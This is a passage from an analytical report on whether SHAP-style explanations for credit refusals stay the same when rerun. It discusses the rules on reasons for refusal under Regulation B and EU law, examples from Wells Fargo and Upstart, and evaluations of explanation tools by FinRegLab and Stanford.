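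Five runs are a reasonable first check, but they can only reveal frequent changes. If all five rank the same feature first, the chance that another run would rank a different one first could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 30 matching runs, that limit falls to about 10 per cent. Estimating the gap between two features' scores, and its standard error, is usually more efficient because scores contain more information than ranks.

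The analyst can also decide in advance which gaps are too small to matter. Separating the loan applicant's top two features by two standard errors would take 19 runs of 100 background rows. If the lender treats any gap below 0.01 as a tie, three runs are enough, because they reduce the standard error to 0.005. The lender can then name both features without ranking them. If the two features would lead to different actions, testing those actions directly is more useful than doing many more runs.

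Exact computation makes sense when it takes little computation, as with ten or fewer features, linear models and many tree models, or when reruns of an approximate method would take as much. With 16 features, evaluating all 65,536 coalitions takes the same work as 64 runs of 1,024 coalitions each. Even with exact values, lenders need to test different background samples, unless they use the whole intended population.

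Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that in an institution, an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than no explanation, because it creates a false impression of transparency. This argument is convincing when people act on one run and cannot see the variation. Leonelli also calls the instability a structural result of approximating a complex model with a simpler one. That claim is too broad for SHAP, because larger samples reduce its estimation error, and some abrupt changes in the exact scores reflect abrupt changes in the model.

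Leonelli proposes putting a Bayesian network, an explicit map of how variables depend on one another, between a language model and its decisions. People could then inspect and challenge the reasoning directly. The proposal still needs a way to translate language into the network's variables.

An easier alternative for a lender with a table of customer data is to use a model simple enough to inspect. This is worth considering when individual decisions regularly depend on close rankings and the simpler model is about as accurate. In experiments by Krishna and colleagues, logistic regression correctly classified 74 per cent of test applicants in German Credit, compared with 70 per cent for a neural network and 75 per cent for a random forest. With only 200 test applicants, these differences are too small to show which model is best, but there is no sign that logistic regression was much less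 accurate. The lender would still have to choose the comparison records, and retraining could change the coefficients.

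## Reasons given for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a US lender that refuses an application to give its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them, so a ranked list of features can become a legal statement. Under section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give specific reasons and include the principal ones. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

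### What the letter must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes official comments on the regulation. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets several rules for refusals that come from a credit-scoring system:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the system actually scored, and may not include any others.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with credit.
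- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is acceptable.
- There is no set number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

Some refusals can be explained without feature attribution. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it has to give the bankruptcy as a reason. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

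For scoring systems, the comments describe two acceptable ways to select reasons. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average, taken either over all applicants or over those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose a scorecard adds up points, and an applicant gets 30 for payment history and 25 for card use.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
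|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Card use | 25 | 45 | 20 | 50 | 25 |

The applicant's larger shortfall is in card use when compared with people who just passed, and in payment history when compared with all applicants. The CFPB accepts both methods, so a lender does not break the rule merely because another acceptable method would have put a different reason first.

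In a scorecard like this one, the shortfalls are the negatives of the marginal Shapley values, and the two averages correspond to two choices of background data. Shapley values extend the same idea to models with interactions. The comments also allow any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either listed method, but do not define "substantially similar".

The rule against naming unscored factors also affects the choice of value function. In the earlier customer file, the conditional version gave a score of 0.065 to a duplicate column that the model ignored. A letter naming this column would be inaccurate, no matter how precisely the lender computed the score.

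### The withdrawn circulars

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular about credit refusals based on complex algorithms. According to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), the CFPB used it to remind lenders to validate the accuracy of any explanation method that only approximates the model. A second circular, in 2023, covered the proper use of the sample forms in Regulation B.

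The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said that it wanted to keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". In an article for lawyers, the National Consumer Law Center counted 67 withdrawn documents and explained how they could still be useful in court (NCLC, 2025, updated two weeks after the withdrawal). The statute, the regulation and the official comments were not on the list, so the duty to give accurate, specific reasons remained.

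Regulation B has since come under dispute for other reasons. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued on 29 October 2026 over the CFPB's decision to remove or narrow three of the regulation's protections. In April 2026, FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology, published *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting*. The framework leaves out a detailed discussion of fair-lending rules because regulators were amending them, but it describes the duty to give reasons as still in force.

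A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires additional disclosures when a lender relies on information from outside sources such as credit bureaus. The source of a feature can therefore affect what the applicant learns. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history, where a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

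### From a risk score to an attribution

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) developed a procedure for explaining credit refusals at Wells Fargo. It uses Baseline Shapley, the version of Shapley attribution with a single reference record.

1. The lender chooses a reference record that its model would approve.
2. It runs the model on every mixture of the applicant's values and the reference values.
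3. It applies the Shapley formula to the log-odds of default, which divides the difference between the two records among the features.
4. It ranks the features that raised the applicant's risk.

With ten features, the second step takes 1,024 model evaluations. Nair and colleagues consider the calculation practical for up to about 20 features, or roughly a million evaluations. The procedure uses no random sampling, so a second run on the same model, applicant and reference gives the same scores.

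They demonstrated it on simulated data for 50,000 credit-card customers, using a neural network that refused anyone with a default risk above 25 per cent. The reference record had the 75th-percentile value for each feature and a risk of 1.6 per cent. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4 per cent. The applicant's log-odds of default exceeded the reference's by 3.24. The age of the applicant's credit file accounted for 1.93 of this difference, and credit inquiries in the past year for 1.01. No other feature's contribution reached 0.2.

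This applicant missed the cut-off by only 0.22 in log-odds. About 93 per cent of the difference being attributed lies between the reference and the cut-off, so the scores mainly explain why the applicant was riskier than a very safe customer. Comparing the applicant with someone who had only just passed could give a different ranking. A lender using the 75th percentile would have to show that its reasons were substantially similar to those from one of the CFPB's two methods.

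Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open but discuss some alternatives. The lender could use the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, or the nearest one the applicant could reach by changing only certain features. These references are more useful to someone planning to reapply. But they differ between applicants, which makes them harder to explain to customers, and they depend on a decision boundary that the lender has only estimated.

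### Grouping related features

A second applicant had a predicted risk of 85.8 per cent. When the features were scored separately, the four largest contributions came from accounts late in the past year (1.85), the amount past due (1.71), the age of the credit file (1.57) and accounts late in the past six months (0.98). If a letter listed these as the reasons for refusal, three of the four would concern late payments.

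Nair and colleagues therefore grouped related features and treated each group as a single feature, present or absent as a whole. Other lenders score the features separately and then add up the scores in each group. The table compares the two methods for this applicant.

| Group | Separate scores, added up | Group scored as one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Age of credit file | 1.565 | 1.785 |
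| Balances | −0.173 | −0.328 |
| Card and loan utilisation | −0.025 | −0.018 |
| Credit inquiries | 0 | 0 |

Either way, only two groups, late payments and the age of the credit file, raised the risk, so the letter would give those two reasons. The file-age score changed even though that feature was alone in its group, because grouping the other features changed the coalitions used to calculate the score.

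The two methods can also rank the reasons differently. Suppose two payment features and a short credit history together add 0.12 to the risk, but only when all three are present, and a short history adds another 0.01 by itself. Adding the payment features' separate scores gives 0.08 for payments and 0.05 for history. Treating payments as one feature gives 0.06 for payments and 0.07 for history. A lender with room for only one of these reasons would list payments under the first method and history under the second.

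In one approach that FinRegLab describes, the lender adds up the Shapley values of the features in each group. FinRegLab considers this valid because the sums keep their meaning. The sum is indeed the part of the difference assigned to those features when they are treated separately. It may differ from the value the group would receive as a single feature, so a lender should specify which one it reports.

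In FinRegLab's example, four features about card delinquencies score 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, and fill all four places for reasons in the letter. Grouping them into one reason with a score of 0.70 leaves room for high credit utilisation (0.20), unsecured balances (0.10) and a recent bankruptcy (0.10).

Grouping can also hide a reason. If one feature in a group adds 0.15 to the risk and another subtracts 0.12, the group scores only 0.03 and may drop off the list, even though the unfavourable feature could have been a principal reason. A very broad group, such as "credit history", might always come first but give the applicant almost no information.

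### How one lender writes the reasons

The online lender Upstart outlines its process in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. An adverse action notice is the formal letter that reports a refusal or another unfavourable decision. Upstart has a commercial interest in persuading regulators and customers that its models can be explained, and it gives no test results.

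Its software computes a SHAP value for each feature, adds up the values in predefined groups and ranks the groups by how much they counted against the applicant. In one example, a group called "Recent Inquiries" contains three features: the number of credit inquiries in the past six months, the number of days in the past 30 with at least one inquiry, and the total number of inquiries on file. If this group is among the main causes of the refusal, the letter tells the applicant that their credit report contains a high number of recent inquiries.

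Before printing "high", the software checks whether the applicant's values are consistent with that word. The check matters because a model can penalise both extremes. FinRegLab points out that very low credit use can also predict default, so "credit usage too high" would be false for some applicants. As Upstart describes it, though, the check does not test whether a lower value would have reduced the applicant's risk. In one model from the earlier examples, using less of a card limit raised the predicted risk.

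Nair and colleagues deal with direction earlier, by training the model so that the predicted risk never falls when any one of six of the ten features gets worse. When applicants are compared with a single reference record, an applicant who is worse than the reference on one of those six features can never receive a favourable score for it.

Upstart words a reason differently when information is missing. If an applicant did not report their savings, Upstart gives the reason as a lack of information about savings, because "current savings" would imply that it had seen the figure and found it too low. Upstart also planned to have a language model helping to draft the messages by the end of 2024, with a person revising each draft.

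Upstart does not say which comparison group it uses, how many coalitions or background rows it samples, or how often its letters change when it reruns the calculation. Those details determine how far an applicant can rely on a reason near the bottom of the list.

### Different letters and inaccurate letters

The table applies the CFPB's comments to each step of the process. It is an interpretation, because the comments set no limit on the error in an attribution.

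| Step | Different but accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | The lender switches from all applicants to those who just passed | A few cluster centres stand in for those applicants and change the main reasons |
| Sampling | Two nearly equal reasons swap places | A clear principal reason drops off the list |
| Ranking | The lender lists five reasons instead of four | The lender ranks by absolute score and lists a factor that lowered the risk |
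| Grouping | Three late-payment features become one reason | A favourable feature cancels out a principal reason |
| Wording | "Card use" replaces "card use too high" | The letter blames high card use when low use raised the risk |
| Retraining | A new application gets reasons from the new model | The lender uses the new model to explain an old refusal |

The simulated applicant whose leading reason changed from delinquency to card borrowing belongs in the middle column, because both comparison groups were people who had just passed. The German applicant with no stable top feature is closer to the last column, because a letter based on a single run could have named a factor that barely counted.

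Many changes in rank do not affect the content of the letter, because the CFPB does not require lenders to list reasons in order of importance. When the fourth and fifth reasons are almost tied, the lender can print both, since four reasons is a recommendation, not a limit.

Regulation B gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. Kernel SHAP took roughly ten seconds per person in the earlier tests on ten features, so even dozens of reruns would fit within the deadline. Lenders that decide online within seconds can still save the model and comparison records and check doubtful cases before sending the letter.

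### The 2023 evaluation of explanation tools

In 2023 FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford published an evaluation of tools that lenders could already buy or download. Blattner and Spiess trained models on US credit-bureau data from 2009 to 2017. They treated 3,000 people with a predicted default risk above 10 per cent as rejected applicants. For every rejection, five companies and four open-source tools each identified the four features that contributed most.

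Nobody knew the correct reasons for the rejections, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If the model approved that person, something else must have contributed to the rejection. In the second, they improved the values of the four features and measured how far the predicted risk fell.

The table shows average results for the two complex models, a boosted-tree model and a neural network with hundreds of features. "Raw SHAP" refers to the four tools that picked the features with the largest positive scores.

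| Features chosen by | Similar applicants approved | Change in risk after improvement | Rejected applicants who would then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

On these models, raw SHAP clearly identified relevant features, while LIME did little better than chance. Two other tools ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, so a refusal letter based on that ranking could be inaccurate, listing a feature that had helped the applicant. With one of these tools, the model approved 24 per cent of the similar applicants.

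On a logistic regression, one test favoured raw SHAP and the other favoured LIME. The model approved 9 per cent of similar applicants for raw SHAP and 18 per cent for LIME, but improving the features LIME identified reduced the risk by 12 points, compared with 7 for raw SHAP. This is a practical example of the earlier finding that tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results.

Blattner and Spiess also counted how many of the four features two tools shared for the same applicant and complex model. Pairs of raw SHAP tools shared 1.79 features on average, and pairs of LIME tools shared 0.31. The tools differed in their settings (one considered only certain kinds of feature), so these figures combine sampling error with differences in what the tools computed, and do not measure how much one tool varies when rerun.

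The researchers conclude that most disagreement among the better tools disappears after allowing for related features. The counts support this only when the categories of related features are very broad. Sorting the features into 56 categories by type of information and loan raised the raw SHAP overlap from 1.79 to 2.13. Using four categories, such as "mortgage" and "credit card", raised it to 3.10. With categories that broad, a high card balance would match a missed card payment, although an applicant would regard them as different reasons.

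Changing the model had a larger effect. For the same applicants, the features that raw SHAP tools named for the boosted trees and for the neural network overlapped by only 30 per cent. The explanations are not at fault if the two models use different information. The study could not trace the reasons through to a refusal letter, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature descriptions from the companies.

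### The 2026 framework

FinRegLab's 2026 framework draws on discussions with large banks about how they manage machine-learning models. It describes industry practice and has no legal force, and the banks that took part do not necessarily endorse every technique in it.

Many lenders now match the explanation method to the model. For boosted trees they often use a version of TreeSHAP, which removes the error from sampling coalitions, and for neural networks they tend to use Integrated Gradients. Many also replace the SHAP package's default background with approved applicants, because the letter has to explain a refusal. Some compare each applicant with all applicants, and others with the highest possible score. An early practice, rejected in the framework, was to fit a second, simpler model to the first one's outputs and explain that instead.

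It also proposes a test for the finished reasons. The lender replaces the applicant's values for the features behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen top applicant, then runs the model again. The predicted risk should fall, and the reason should move down the list. Repeating this with several good applicants gives an average effect and a confidence interval.

The lender can then run the same test on reasons left out of the letter, to see if any would have improved the score more. This would catch the earlier case, where correcting card use would have helped most but the two largest Shapley values were for other factors. The first part of the test is easier to pass, because the best applicants are better on most factors, so almost any replacement is likely to reduce the risk.

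According to FinRegLab, some differences in accuracy and consistency are normal even with the best tools. It attributes them to the type of model, the size of the comparison sample, the choice of comparison group and other technical details. Only some of these causes produce errors that the lender could reduce, such as noise from a small comparison sample. Treating all the differences as normal could excuse errors in a refusal letter that a slightly longer calculation would have corrected.

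Some lenders check whether similar applicants receive the same reasons for refusal. This can reveal a faulty process, but it would miss an unrepresentative background sample that gives them all the same wrong reason.

### European duties to explain

European applicants have rights under several laws, but none of these laws requires a ranked list of features. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a contract for ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment.

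The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling the customer how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing rights.

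A lender can give the kind of explanation the court suggested without using attribution. In the loan example, the lender could tell the applicant that, without the late payments, their risk would have been 0.40, low enough to pass the cut-off of 0.45. Calculating that risk takes one model evaluation and has no sampling error.

Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers ask for a clear explanation of the assessment when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether they can repay. The explanation covers the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and ask for a review by a person. EU member states had to apply the directive through their national laws from 20 November 2026.

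Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. The right covers high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, but applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act as adopted in 2024 set this article to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that classification.

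### Whether the same explanation has to come out twice

None of these US or European rules expressly requires a lender to get the same attribution when it reruns the calculation. Regulation B requires accuracy and allows several methods. The European rules require explanations that people can understand, and under the court's ruling the explanation must reflect what the company actually did with the person's data.

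The reasons a lender gives must still be accurate, which limits how much they can vary. Suppose a lender runs its attribution method twice for one refusal, with the same model and intended comparison group, and a factor comes first in one list of reasons but is missing from the other. Unless several factors are nearly tied, at least one list has either left out a principal reason or included a minor one. An applicant who obtained both lists would have good grounds to question the refusal letter.

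A rule requiring only repeatable explanations would not prevent this, because a lender could comply by fixing the random seed. A more useful rule would require lenders to vary the seed and the sampled comparison records, and to show that the principal reasons stay on the list.
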